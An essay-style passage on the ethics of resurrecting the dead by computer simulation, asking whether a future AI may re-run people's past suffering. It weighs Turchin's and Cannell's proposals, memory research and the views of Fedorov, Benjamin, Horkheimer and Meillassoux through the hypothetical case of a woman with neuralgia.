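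This is relevant to Cannell's claim that few people prefer non-existence. In this study, people who skip an activity keep all its results and lose only the experience, so the answers suggest that people put up with much of their lives for the sake of what it leads to. They do not show that people would refuse to live their whole lives again, since a woman who would skip the dentist and the commute could still think her life as a whole was worth living. The figure also counts an hour of ironing the same as an hour of neuralgia, though most people would do years of ironing to avoid a week of Edith's attacks.

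Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) is closer to the trade Cannell has in mind. The blog's author asked followers on Twitter and Tumblr to choose between suffering and oblivion in several imaginary situations, considering only their own happiness, and 1,090 people took part. One question was how sure they would have to be of going to heaven before they preferred a world with both heaven and hell to one where death is the end. Of those who answered, 320 demanded certainty, 69 would accept certain damnation, and the rest gave answers throughout the range in between. These were volunteers from the audience of one unusual blog, so the proportions mean little, but it is striking how widely people with so many shared interests disagreed. A re-run is a better offer than this gamble, because its hell is finite and heaven is certain to follow if the resurrector keeps the promise, so some of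 the 320 might accept it.

Another question was whether to die painlessly now or work sixteen hours a day as a McDonald's cashier until death. One commenter's first impulse was to die, but on reflection he preferred the job, because he could try it and choose a painless death at any time. His reasoning is sensible, but it would fail in a re-run, because Edith cannot try a year of her old life and then decide whether to continue.

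People also disagree about when a life is too bad to be worth living. *What We Owe the Future* cites a study in which seventy people were asked to place that point on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. About half gave answers implying that no rung was that bad, while a significant minority gave answers implying that a life on the bottom rung was infinitely bad. Some had misunderstood the question, and MacAskill treats the results with caution. Still, if people disagree even roughly this much, a resurrector who assumed Edith had the average person's preferences could be badly wrong about her.

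None of the people in these studies had died in agony. Hardly anyone fills in a questionnaire during an attack of trigeminal neuralgia. People who answer afterwards have had time to decide that the pain was bearable, and someone who dies in agony never has that time. A second life would provide it, but the dead would then be judging pain that was already over, like Parfit's patient after his operation. Survey results also can't substitute for Edith's consent. If ninety-nine people in a hundred would accept her illness in exchange for a thousand good years, she probably would too, but she might be the one who would refuse.

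### People who did not want to live

Suppose Edith had a neighbour, Walter Pike, who drowned himself in 1890. Turchin expects that a future AI could solve most of the problems that lead to suicide, such as unrequited love, humiliation or intense pain. That is plausible, and many people who survive an attempt are later glad they did. If the AI already had Walter's mind, this would be a fair argument for waking him and offering him help.

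But the AI does not have Walter's mind. To get it, the AI has to take him through the same despair and make sure he goes into the river on the same day as before. A doctor would struggle to justify driving a man to suicide in order to treat him afterwards.

For extreme cases, Turchin suggests splitting the person. He thinks of people as made up of many parts with different goals, not all of which want to die. The AI could separate Walter into one personality that wants to live and another that wants to disappear, and then turn off the second. This at least tries to respect both wishes, but it happens only after the re-run, when both parts have already been through everything Walter wanted to escape. It is also unclear whether the suicidal personality would be a person or only a part of Walter. If it is a person, the AI has created someone whose whole existence consists of wanting to die,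 and then killed him. If it is only a part, the AI has obtained Walter's agreement by removing the part that objected, a method that could make anyone agree to anything.

Removing Walter's despair afterwards also defeats the purpose of the simulation. If the AI is willing to do that, it is hard to see why it had to put him through the despair at all.

Other people might refuse in writing. Turchin argues that an AI should not always take such a refusal literally. If a woman refuses because she is afraid of being revived by a hostile AI, a benevolent AI that took her literally would leave her dead, while a hostile one would ignore her, so her refusal only increases the chance that a hostile one will bring her back. Turchin concludes that a benevolent AI should act on what she would want if she understood this. That is a reasonable answer to her fear, but it does not answer someone who refuses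 because she does not want to have her illness again. The Forum post leaves even less room for refusal, calling it a great evil to consign a mind to oblivion, whatever the person has done. That is a good reason not to destroy people as a punishment, but it does not address Walter's case, because he chose oblivion himself.

### People re-run for someone else's sake

Cannell's argument is strongest for people whom somebody in the future badly wants back. Cannell says the others may be "brought along for the ride." Walter could be one of them. Perhaps nobody remembers him, but he lived next door to Edith, and his death upset her enough that she would not be quite the same woman without it. The AI would then re-run Walter's despair to recreate Edith more accurately. If only one person in a hundred would refuse to go through their life again, the hundred billion people in Cannell's simulation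 would include a billion who were there against their will.

Turchin argues that nobody is merely brought along. If the AI revives only Edith, she will be lonely, and she will feel the same duty to her parents and other dead relatives that her descendants felt to her. They will feel it towards theirs, and so on until everyone is back. A commenter under Cannell's post predicted the same process, in which the first immortals revive the parents who just missed immortality, and those parents ask for their own parents. This may well be how it would happen. Walter is somebody's lost son, so his mother would have a reason to want him back. But she would be choosing the pain for him, and he is an adult who decided otherwise.

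Turchin would let people opt out of the simulation and would replace them with unconscious background figures wherever they appear in other people's lives. This would work well for a man who once sold Edith a newspaper, but it would be much harder for her brother, because the figure would have to behave as he did, in conversation and in letters, for most of her life. To do that without simulating his mind, the AI would already need very detailed information about him. If the imitation were poor, Edith would grow up differently and come back as a different woman. A figure good enough to fool her for decades might also be conscious.

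If such figures did work, the AI could run Edith's life with only Edith conscious, then run her brother's in the same way, and never re-run anyone for somebody else's benefit. This would give up the computing power that Turchin expects to save by simulating everyone together, and a hundred billion separate histories would need a great deal of it. The AI would also need to know before it started which of the dead were willing, and it would have to judge Edith's willingness from four letters to her brother.

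## The view that the dead can be rebuilt without their worst pain

Replacing Edith's brother with an unconscious figure would spare him, but Edith would still go through her illness. Several proposals try to spare her too, either by leaving the worst pain out of the re-run or by recovering her mind without a re-run. They all risk making the recreated Edith less like the original. How much less depends mostly on whether an AI can work out what pain did to a person without making anyone feel it.

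### Cutting out the worst moments

Turchin has two versions of the simplest proposal. In one, the simulation skips moments of unbearable suffering and supplies only their results. The AI stops the simulated Edith as an attack begins and restarts her afterwards, with her mind changed as the attack would have changed it. The other version, *blunting*, switches off or weakens the felt pain while keeping its effects on the mind. Edith's body still flinches and cries out, but nobody feels anything. Turchin and colleagues say that such people would turn into p-zombies while the pain lasted. A p-zombie, or philosophical zombie, is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences.

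Both versions need a threshold of pain above which the AI steps in. Turchin would set it "rather high", at a level that most people never reach, such as the pain of dying in flames. He wants to protect fidelity, since cuts that most people never need will not change who they are. This threshold would leave in most people's suffering, including nearly all the pain of toothache, hunger, childbirth and bereavement. Walter's despair, which was not bodily pain, would probably stay in too.

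Suppose Edith had ten attacks a day, each lasting a minute. Over nine years that makes 32,850 attacks, or about 550 hours of pain. If one attack in twenty was as bad as burning, the AI would cut about 27 hours and leave about 520. It would also keep her fear of the next attack, which may have filled much of the time between attacks. A lower threshold would spare her more, but the AI would then have to make up more of her life.

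Dying in flames is also an unusually easy case, because a man who burns to death has no later life for the pain to affect. The AI could save his mind before the fire reached him, and he would lose only his last few minutes. The same is true of any agony at the end of life. Turchin has the AI save each mind at death, but it could do so earlier. It could save a cancer patient's mind a month before death and put an unconscious figure in the bed, so that the family's lives went on as before. The patient would wake up with a month missing, and few people would think that a different person had woken up.

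Taken further, this would spare Edith her whole illness. The AI could save her mind in 1884, before the first attack, and she would begin her second life with nine years missing. Some people would gladly accept that, but others might have done their best work or had a child while they were ill. The AI's work would also be harder to check. If Edith wrote all four letters after 1884, the AI could compare a simulated woman of forty-two with them only by letting her live on until she wrote them, which would take her through the neuralgia. An unconscious figure could write letters in her place, but they would test the simulation only if the AI could already predict what this particular woman would have written.

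### The dilemma

The AI can skip an attack and keep its effects only if it knows what those effects are. If it can work them out without running the attack, it may not need the re-run at all, as Turchin concedes. Otherwise, it has to guess part of what the woman was like after the attack.

Blunting the pain is also difficult because the whole scheme assumes that the same computation always produces the same experience. If so, an AI that ran every step of an attack in Edith's simulated brain would produce the pain too. To blunt it, the AI would have to replace the attack with a different and probably cruder computation that ended in nearly the same state. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether p-zombies are possible, and they mention the idea that consciousness is a general side effect of computation.

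Such a shortcut may exist for some kinds of pain, because someone can predict part of a life without being able to predict all of it. A doctor can be fairly sure that a man who breaks his leg in May will limp in June, without knowing whom he will marry. Some effects of neuralgia are similarly predictable. Most people whose faces hurt in a cold wind come to dread it, so the AI could give Edith the dread without the attacks. Her four-thousandth attack also probably changed her much less than her first, so the AI might run a few in full and extrapolate the effects of the rest.

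Other effects are more like the marriage. Pain can lead a woman to pray harder or to give up praying. Edith may have made up her mind about God during one painful night, and an AI that skipped that night would have to guess what she decided.

Small errors in the AI's estimates of each attack would also add up. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of attacks. After 32,850 attacks, it is about 181 times the error in one. If every estimate is wrong in the same direction, for example because the AI makes Edith a little too patient each time, the total is 32,850 times the error in one. The AI could correct this only where the letters mentioned something relevant.

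Turchin's dilemma is too strict if it means that an AI must be able to predict everything or nothing, since an AI could predict some of a person's experiences but not others. It could skip the predictable ones, including both pain and ordinary experiences such as a morning of bookbinding, and run only the moments it could neither predict nor leave out. For many people, those would include some of the worst moments of their lives. Turchin's trade-off remains for those moments, because the AI could recreate the person more faithfully only by causing more suffering.

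### Filling the gap

Turchin suggests settling some of these moments at random instead of predicting them. He imagines someone who has a toothache all night and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. There is no record of the decision. The AI could find the answer by simulating the whole night, but it could instead skip the night and use a quantum random generator to pick the decision. Each decision would then occur in some branches of the world, as with the man who was called either Smith or Simpson.

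Every such choice reduces the share of branches that contain the right man. With two equally likely outcomes each time, ten skipped nights leave him in one branch in 1,024, and one skipped night a month for nine years leaves him in fewer than one in 10³². The AI could improve his chances by weighting the odds. If nine people in ten would pay for the implant, and the other choices had similar odds, a man who always did the usual thing would still be the right man after ten skipped nights in about 35 per cent of branches. For a man who often did something unusual, this weighting would be worse than a fair coin. Unless civilisations elsewhere are making the same random choices, the man's family get somebody who made some different decisions.

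A night of toothache also affects more than the man's decision about his tooth. He may have quarrelled with his wife at three in the morning, or sworn never to neglect his health again. If the AI chooses only whether he buys the implant, he may have a new tooth and no memory of why he wanted it. The AI therefore has to invent a night that fits the result. The more it invents, the more it assembles a mind directly, and the more likely it is to produce the inconsistent memories that MakoYass warned about.

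The AI could also fill a gap with unconscious stand-ins. Turchin and colleagues distinguish simple characters with pre-programmed behaviour from full p-zombies, which would behave exactly like real people. A simulated famine in which stand-ins replaced all the victims throughout would contain no hunger, but it would bring none of those victims back.

Stand-ins would work better for short periods in which people do very little. Somebody having an attack of neuralgia may just hold still and wait, and a simple program could imitate that for a minute much more easily than it could imitate Edith's brother for decades. The customers in Edith's shop would notice nothing. But afterwards the AI would have to put the real Edith back in a state that fitted what had happened, so it would still need to know what the attack had done to her.

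### Memories of unfelt pain

If the AI managed all this, Edith would remember attacks that nobody had felt during the re-run. Turchin and colleagues accept that people recovered this way could have "bleak and false memories" of their worst times. One might doubt that a woman with such memories is a faithful copy.

The copy is Edith by Turchin's own test, provided that she cannot tell from her inner experience that she is the copy. By 1893 an attack from 1886 existed in the original Edith only as memories and other after-effects, and the copy has those too. Her memories may also be true. If she is Edith, she did have that attack in 1886, and she remembers it correctly as long as the AI got the details right. If she is not Edith, the memory is false, but the resurrection has failed anyway.

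If a real memory has to come from the event itself, through a continuous process in one brain, then the copy's memory of a skipped attack is a forgery. But re-running the attack would only give her a real memory of a second, simulated attack. So people who accept that a copy can be Edith have little reason to insist that the copy feel everything again for the sake of her memories. They might reasonably worry about the memories themselves, since a vivid memory of agony can hurt, and the AI would be putting it there deliberately.

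The AI therefore has to reproduce what the pain left in Edith's mind, which may be quite different from what she felt. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly divided 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Half had the usual procedure. For the other half, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. Patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10. The worst pain averaged about 8 in both groups, but pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 in the modified procedure and 2.5 in the usual one. Patients who had the extra minutes later remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 out of 10 against 4.9. The procedure's length had almost no correlation with how bad people remembered it to be (0.10,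 where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

A well-known cold-water experiment gives similar evidence. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes how participants held a hand in 14°C water for a minute, and on another occasion did the same but kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. Nearly 70 per cent then chose to repeat the longer trial, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013). People seem to judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule.

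If the length of an illness hardly affects how people remember it, the AI may be able to leave out most of Edith's attacks and still give her roughly the right memories. But Turchin's threshold would remove the worst moments, which she remembers best, and keep the long stretches of lesser pain that she would mostly have forgotten. The AI would reproduce her memories more accurately by running one terrible attack and skipping a thousand ordinary ones, but somebody would have to feel that attack.

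A colonoscopy lasts about half an hour, so it is a poor guide to nine years of illness. Even there, average pain predicted patients' memories better than peak pain did, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.44, so the lesser pain mattered too. The rule also weakens with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites earlier research which found that, between three and seven weeks after an event, people start to judge it more from general knowledge and less from the details. By 1893 Edith may have remembered little about 1886 beyond a few dreadful days and the fact that it had been a bad year. An AI could perhaps write memories like those without simulating much of the year.

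Redelmeier and colleagues also checked whether patients returned for another colonoscopy over the following years. Of those given the extra minutes, 53 per cent did, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Chance could easily explain that gap, though a difference did appear once the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories. A modest change in patients' memories therefore had at most a modest effect on their later behaviour. If that holds more widely, the AI could get Edith's memories slightly wrong without greatly changing the rest of her life.

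People can also be in pain and remember nothing. Anaesthetists test for this with the isolated forearm technique, described in *General Anesthesia*. A tourniquet keeps the paralysing drug out of one arm, so a conscious patient can squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when asked. In *Incidence of connected consciousness after tracheal intubation*, 12 of 260 anaesthetised patients squeezed, and 5 of those 12 squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. In another study, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), about one in ten of 338 younger adults responded, and nearly half of those confirmed they were in pain. None of them remembered the commands afterwards.

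The evidence from ordinary sedation is less clear. Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, followed 1,043 patients who received an anaesthetic that often burns as it goes in. About 65 per cent reacted, for example by grimacing, complaining or pulling a hand away, but only 9.8 per cent remembered any pain the next day. Some of those reactions may have been reflexes in people who were losing consciousness before they felt much. *Midazolam for sedation before procedures in adults and children*, a systematic review, examined whether a common sedative stops people remembering an endoscopy. The results of its two relevant trials, with 359 patients, were too inconsistent to answer the question.

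Pain that leaves no memory can be cut with the least loss. If Edith had a tooth out under ether in 1887 and stirred in pain but didn't remember it, the AI could skip the operation and lose almost nothing. But *General Anesthesia* warns that such patients may keep implicit memories, which affect people who can't recall them.

But all these patients felt pain and then forgot it, whereas blunting has to produce the memories and every other effect of pain in someone who never felt it. The hospital studies do not show that this is possible. They also would not justify an AI running the pain in full and then deleting the memory, because the patients who squeezed a second time were in pain, regardless of what they remembered the next day.

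### Recovering a mind without running the life

An AI that could infer Edith's mind from what she left behind would have no painful moments to skip. Turchin calls one version of this "deductive Bayesian reasoning". The AI considers many hypotheses about who Edith was and treats each trace of her as evidence for or against them. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis *h* given the evidence *e* is proportional to

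*P*(*e* | *h*) × *P*(*h*).

*P*(*h*) is how probable such a woman was to begin with, which the AI could estimate from general knowledge of the period. *P*(*e* | *h*) is how likely she would have been to write these four letters. Turchin expects the calculation to be difficult and to need an AI that can draw very strong conclusions from very small pieces of data.

Estimating the second of these probabilities could bring the suffering back. The surest way to find out how likely a woman was to write a certain letter during a bad week in 1891 is to simulate her having that week. An AI that did this for a million candidates would simulate a million such weeks, even if it only wanted the probabilities. It could avoid these simulations by using cruder estimates of how people in pain write letters, but its picture of Edith would then be cruder too. With only four letters, a great many different women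 would fit about equally well, however clever the AI was.

More evidence would help, and a commenter under *Resurrection through simulation* suggested looking for it in space. Light constantly leaves the earth and interacts weakly with interstellar dust, so a vast telescope built around the sun, about fifty times as far out as the earth, might gather enough light to reconstruct a recording of history. The commenter wondered whether an AI could turn such a recording into minds without "basically instantiating the pain that happened", but admitted to being hazy about it. The light would show Edith walking to her shop, but very little of what she did indoors and nothing of what she thought. It would miss her inner voice, the sentences she said to herself, which Cannell says elsewhere in the comments is probably some of the most important information for reconstructing a person's thoughts.

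Cannell told the commenter that recreating minds accurately requires an accurate history, including its traumatised people. The AI could repair them only after their simulated deaths. There might be some leeway, but lives are so connected that changing much would produce largely different people. This is a good argument against curing Edith in 1884, since everyone around her would notice. It is a weaker argument against sparing her the feeling of an attack while she looks just as ill, if that is possible.

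Researchers can already predict some of what a living person will say without simulating the person's life. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2026), Park, Zou and colleagues gave language models two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, their survey answers, or both, and had the models answer further questions as those people would. They scored the models' accuracy relative to how well people matched their own answers two weeks later. The abstract, which also circulates under the title *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reports scores of 83 per cent for interviews, 82 for surveys and 86 for both. For someone who repeats 80 per cent of their own answers, a score of 86 per cent means the model gets about 69 per cent of the answers right. Models given only demographic details scored 74 per cent, so much of the score came from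 knowing what sort of person was answering. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person, though it seems to be enough for a sense of their attitudes. Brunet's *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that matching a questionnaire is only one part of resembling someone, and that people who knew the original well are likely to be much harder to fool over a long period. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) adds that simulated answers can be less varied and less stable than human ones. The participants in the study had also already lived their lives and could describe them to an interviewer or in a survey, whereas Edith left four letters and can't answer questions.

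### Running history backwards

The moral argument for running the simulation backwards is that the AI would recover people at the end of their lives, when their suffering was already over from their own point of view. But that is equally true when Edith wakes up after a forward re-run, so a backward run can only be better if it contains less felt pain.

It might be possible to recreate Edith without re-running any of her pain. Suppose an AI could measure everything that remains of her body and its surroundings, and calculate backwards to the moment of her death in 1893. It would then have her mind, complete with every effect of the neuralgia, and could stop there without re-running the nine years that caused them. This method would be ideal, since it would recreate her perfectly without putting her through the illness again. But an AI starting from some date in the far future would have to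 calculate its way back through everything that had affected those remains since 1893, and perhaps through the lives of everyone born in the meantime, which could mean running both world wars in reverse.

It is hard to say whether the people in those wars would feel anything in a backward run. Their simulated brains would pass through the same states as in a forward run, but from last to first. In each state a soldier would remember the earlier part of his life and expect the later part, so he could not tell that the computer was working backward. If experience depends only on which states the computer produces, all the pain is there. If it depends on earlier states causing later ones, as a wound causes a scream, there may be no pain, because the computer derives the wound from the scream. Assuming that the same computation produces the same experience does not settle this, since working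 out Monday from Tuesday is a different computation from working out Tuesday from Monday. A careful resurrector would have to allow that a backward run might contain all the suffering of a forward one.

Cannell rejects full reversal as impractical and thinks even random guessing would probably take fewer resources than it would. An AI with only ordinary records could still reason backwards from the letter in which Edith refused to go to Canada to the sort of woman who would have written it. But many lives could have led to the same letter. To choose between them, the AI would need either a good way of predicting people without running them or many forward runs, most of which would be drafts.

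## The view that past sufferers are owed a second life

Cannell and Turchin treat the suffering in a past life as a drawback of bringing somebody back, but other writers treat it as a reason to try. On their view, Edith's nine years of neuralgia make her death harder to accept, and a civilisation that could give her another life would wrong her by leaving her dead. Fedorov's argument, the oldest of these, starts from what the dead gave us.

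### Fedorov's debt

According to Patheos' *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, Fedorov believed that humanity has a duty to help raise the dead because we owe them everything we are, especially our lives. Nikolai Berdyaev's essay *The Religion of Resusciative Resurrection* explains that for Fedorov a man has an obligation "not only to his sons, but also to his fathers."

Fedorov makes the debt collective. In the passages translated in *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*, each person is "a son of all the deceased fathers", so nobody can settle the debt by raising only their own family. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov* describes the goal as a heaven "to be shared by all who ever lived." Fedorov also expects people to do the work themselves. According to Dobieszewski, he distinguished *voskresenie*, God's resurrection of people, from *voskreshenie*, the raising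 of the dead that God accomplishes through people, and built his philosophy on the latter.

Fedorov addresses past suffering in his attack on progress. Chepurin and Dubilet quote him calling progress "generational egoism", because each generation builds on the ashes of earlier ones and then judges them. "Progress is true hell," he wrote, and the proper human task is to lead its victims out. A passenger on a Victorian railway, for example, benefited from labourers who died digging the tunnels and never rode the train. Fedorov thought the socialists of his time saw only part of this inequality. They wanted to close the gap between rich and poor, but a revolution that made all the living equal would do nothing for the dead labourers.

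Neither argument fits Edith very well. A debt for the gift of life depends on how much the dead gave, not on how much they suffered, so it would be large for a contented farmer with twelve children and almost nothing for a girl who died of burns at six. The argument about progress does consider suffering, but only suffering from which somebody else gained, and nobody gained from Edith's neuralgia. Fedorov can still include both her and the girl because he counts all the dead as kin, but then the debt rests on kinship, and Edith's illness adds nothing to it.

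A re-run would also be a strange way to repay a debt, because it would harm the person who is owed. To give Edith a second life, an AI would make her live through the neuralgia again. Fedorov's plan to rebuild the bodies of the dead would have hurt nobody.

### A second chance for particular people

The Effective Altruism Forum post about righting past wrongs does not claim that past sufferers are owed a second life. Its author normally cares only about the total amount of happiness in the world, no matter who has it, but was trying out a view on which it matters that particular people's lives go well and that their wishes come true. The idea came from a friend who was saving his thoughts digitally so that somebody could one day rebuild his mind. At first the author doubted that written words would be enough. It came to seem more feasible because a rich future civilisation could make an enormous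 number of near copies, human minds have a great deal in common, and DNA would supply some of the missing information.

The author guesses that between a thousand and a million plausible copies would be enough to recover someone who leaves a large digital footprint today, but calls the figure completely made up. The suggested test is whether the dead person would recognise themselves in one of the copies after a long and careful examination.

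The moral case rests on a strong intuition that anyone should have a second chance if murder or disease cut their life short, or if their life was mostly unfulfilled and full of suffering. This covers Edith and the six-year-old girl, and it applies whether or not someone was to blame for an early death.

The author has plenty of doubts. Work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, seems overwhelmingly more important. If future minds could be far happier than any recovered person, each resurrection would use resources that could do much more good. Many past people may have personalities that make happiness difficult, though the author expects they would choose to change. The most damaging doubt is the author's suspicion that personal identity is a confused concept. If nothing important makes a copy the same person as Edith, it is hard to see how a good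 life for the copy puts right anything that happened to her.

A commenter doubted that the method could work, arguing that no computer could produce the right brain from incomplete information and that nobody could identify it if one did. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and a brain with 82 billion neurons has vastly more possible arrangements. The problem of identification matters less than it seems, because a resurrector who gave every copy a good life would not need to know which of them was Edith. Similarly, someone who owes ten pounds to an unknown person in a village can settle the debt by giving ten pounds to everybody there. But Edith has to be among the copies, and the number of possible brains makes that doubtful unless a rough likeness is enough.

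The post also leaves open how the copies would get their memories. If each had to live through the illness, making a million copies of Edith to compensate for her nine years of neuralgia would cause nine million more years of it.

### Horkheimer and Benjamin

Philosophers argued about justice for the dead long before anyone suggested recovering them by computer. *Solidarity with the Past and the Work of Translation* (Pensky, 2012) describes an exchange between the German thinkers Max Horkheimer and Walter Benjamin. Benjamin wrote about history as if the past were unfinished and the fate of the dead still undecided. Horkheimer objected in a letter of 16 March 1937 that past injustice has happened and is over, and that "the slain are really slain." He argued that anyone who seriously denied this would have to believe in the Last Judgement.

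Horkheimer thought that the horrors of the past might be beyond repair, while its joys and achievements fade because everything passes. For the individual, he wrote, "it is not happiness but unhappiness that is sealed by death." Edith's life fits this description well. Her forty-two good years were already over when she died, and death made the illness the final part of her life.

Benjamin copied the letter into his notes for the unfinished *Arcades Project* and answered it there. He wrote that history is a form of remembrance as well as a science, and that remembrance can make unfinished happiness complete and completed suffering incomplete. He admitted that this was theology, but thought that the experience of remembering rules out seeing history as entirely without theology.

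Suppose, for example, that soldiers shot some striking mill workers in 1880. A later generation that wins what the strikers wanted has, in a sense, completed their hopes. If it also refuses to excuse the shootings as necessary for progress, it reopens a matter that the mill owners considered closed.

Benjamin (1940) returned to the subject in the last text he wrote, which says that there is a secret agreement between past generations and ours, and that "we have been expected upon this earth." He held that nothing that ever happened is lost for history, but that only a redeemed humanity would receive the whole of its past. Bohn (2019), in *Historiography and Remembrance*, points to Benjamin's warning that the past has a claim on us which "cannot be settled cheaply." Benjamin's editor, Rolf Tiedemann, sided with Horkheimer. Tiedemann wrote that nobody can make past suffering good, and that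 an idea like Benjamin's may suit works of art but cannot justify a politics. Bohn replies that remembering the defeated prepares people to act against injustice in the present.

For Benjamin, doing justice to the dead meant taking up their cause. Pensky says Horkheimer never took him to mean that remembrance could undo the deaths of the slaughtered. Pensky also describes Christian Lenhardt's later argument that a generation which finally achieved justice would enjoy it at the expense of everyone who had suffered on the way. Lenhardt's model for what the living should do for them is the Roman cult of the *manes*, the collective spirits of the dead, to whom the living would offer thanks, honour and affection, or possibly revenge. Nobody in this tradition proposes giving the dead another life, and Pensky finds it far from clear what the present can owe the past, or whether talk of such a debt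 is more than rhetoric.

Technological resurrection would answer half of Horkheimer's objection. If Edith could come back, she would not be permanently dead, even without a Last Judgement. But her nine years of pain would still have happened. A second life could make the illness a bad period in a long life instead of the end of a short one, which is probably as close as a second life can come to making her suffering incomplete. Relief during the suffering itself, which Turchin proposes elsewhere, would come closer.

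Horkheimer saw the finality of past suffering as a reason for despair. But that finality is also a consolation, because nobody can go through the suffering again unless someone re-runs it.

### Meillassoux's spectres

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux comes closer to demanding resurrection. In *Spectral Dilemma*, Meillassoux (2006) asks how the living can mourn people who died terribly, such as children, or parents who knew that their children were about to die the same way. He calls these dead *spectres*, whether their deaths were natural or violent, because the living cannot come to terms with what happened to them.

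Meillassoux sets out the problem through two imaginary speakers. A believer says that he could accept his own extinction but not that of the victims. He has to hope that they will have "another chance to live", because otherwise life is vain. An atheist answers that the God who gave them this chance would also have let them die when he could easily have saved them. To be happy in his company, the victims would have to love him, so he would have to change them until they mistook evil for good. The atheist considers this worse than death and would rather leave the dead in peace. Each speaker therefore despairs, either of God or of any future for the dead.

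Meillassoux's solution is that God does not exist but might one day begin to. A god who appeared in the future would be innocent of everything that had happened before, and might raise the dead. This would break the current laws of nature, but Meillassoux follows David Hume in arguing that nobody has proved those laws must stay the same. He concludes that they could change at any moment for no reason. As Norton explains in *The Spectral Dilemma and the Instauration of the Divine*, Meillassoux thinks matter, life and thought each appeared in a way that nobody could have predicted from what existed before, and a world of justice would be the fourth such arrival. People can hope for it but cannot bring it about. Norton objects that Meillassoux moves justice into another world while claiming to care only about this one.

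Meillassoux rejects the hope that a technically advanced humanity might conquer death. He says this hope relies on some undiscovered law of nature, which he finds too fantastic to support anything serious. Turchin could fairly reply that his procedure needs no new law. It needs an enormous amount of computing, and certain views about consciousness and identity must be true, but that is less to ask than for the laws of nature to change in our favour for no reason.

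Fedorov wanted to rebuild bodies, Benjamin wanted remembrance and political struggle, Horkheimer thought nothing could repair the past, and Meillassoux hoped for a future god. None of them proposed a simulation, so none had to ask whether it would be right to make the victims suffer again to do them justice.

The atheist's speech suggests an answer. An AI built centuries after Edith's death would be as innocent of her illness as Meillassoux's future god, and it would stay innocent if it recovered her without a re-run. If it re-ran the illness, it would inflict nine years of agony that it could have spared her. It would then wake her in a heaven and, under Turchin's procedure, gradually improve her mind. If those improvements made her grateful to the AI, it would have done very nearly what the atheist feared.

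### Who would owe it, and why

Someone who says that future people owe Edith a second life could mean that they owe it in return for something she did, as compensation for a harm, or as help because she had so little. These reasons favour different recipients and put the obligation on different people.

If a second life is owed as repayment, the farmer with twelve children has a stronger claim, and the debtors are whoever benefited from him. If it is owed as compensation, people who were wronged have a stronger claim, such as a prisoner murdered by a camp guard. The obvious debtor is the guard, who is also dead. If it is owed because the worst off have priority, the girl who died at six has a stronger claim, even if nobody was to blame for her death. Similarly, a man who passes a child drowning in a pond ought to pull her out even though he did not push her in.

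A duty to compensate victims can outlive the wrongdoer. Pensky discusses West Germany, where people argued for decades about what their society owed to the victims of National Socialism. In the 1980s some conservative historians wanted to lift the stigma and restore a more normal national pride. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied that after such crimes the country could not simply resume its old traditions. Such an obligation is plausible for a society that inherited the perpetrators' institutions within living memory. But a civilisation ten thousand years from now would probably descend from perpetrators and victims alike, so it would be hard to say that it had inherited the debts of one more than the other.

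Nobody gave Edith neuralgia, so there is no wrongdoer whose debt to her anyone could have inherited. But an AI that re-ran her life would be inflicting the illness on her deliberately. It would owe her compensation for the second nine years, whether or not anyone owed her anything for the first. A defender could not then describe the whole of her second life as a gift, because part of it would be compensation.

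Priority for the worst off is therefore the best reason for helping people like Edith, and it explains why the Forum author puts disease beside murder. But anyone who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to the worst off should also think that harms matter more when they fall on the worst off. On this view, it is worse to re-run nine years of neuralgia for a woman who has already had them than to give the same illness to someone who has been lucky.

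The people with the strongest claims to a second life are often those whose lives it would be worst to re-run. The six-year-old is a fairly easy case, because an AI could record her mind before the fire reached her. A man whom slavers took at five and worked to death at thirty is a much harder case. Hardly anyone has a better claim to a decent life, but nearly all his memories involve suffering, and stopping the simulation before that suffering began would recover a five-year-old child instead of the man.

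### Making new people instead

Another difficulty for priority is that it can favour creating a new person over giving a past sufferer a second life. One simple way to favour the worst off is to value each life at the square root of its good years, so that an extra year matters more to someone who has had few. Suppose the girl had four good years and the farmer had sixty-four. A second life of 36 good years raises the value of her life from 2 to about 6.3 and his from 8 to 10, so it counts for more than twice as much if she gets it. But giving the same 36 years to a new person, who starts from zero, would add 6, compared with about 4.3 for the girl, so the formula favours the new person over both of them. To avoid that result, a defender of priority has to say that people who never exist are not badly off.

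In the practical version of the objection, as Turchin gives it, a resurrection simulation would add to the total suffering in the world, use a great deal of computing, and produce people so badly adapted to their new surroundings that most of their traits would need changing. Creating healthy new people would be far more efficient. Turchin replies with his comparison to the care of the terminally ill, and adds that people have strong bonds with particular individuals. He also cites Fedorov's duty to the fathers.

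The comparison with the sick does show that few people judge spending only by how much happiness it buys. But caring for the sick helps patients who already exist, and it also reassures healthy people that somebody will look after them when they fall ill. A commenter under *Resurrection through simulation* argues similarly that even someone who cares only about total happiness has reason to oppose killing people and replacing them with happier ones, since nobody lives well while expecting to be replaced. A credible promise of resurrection might likewise comfort living people who hear it. Edith died in 1893 without hearing such a promise, so this comfort gives nobody a reason to bring her back.

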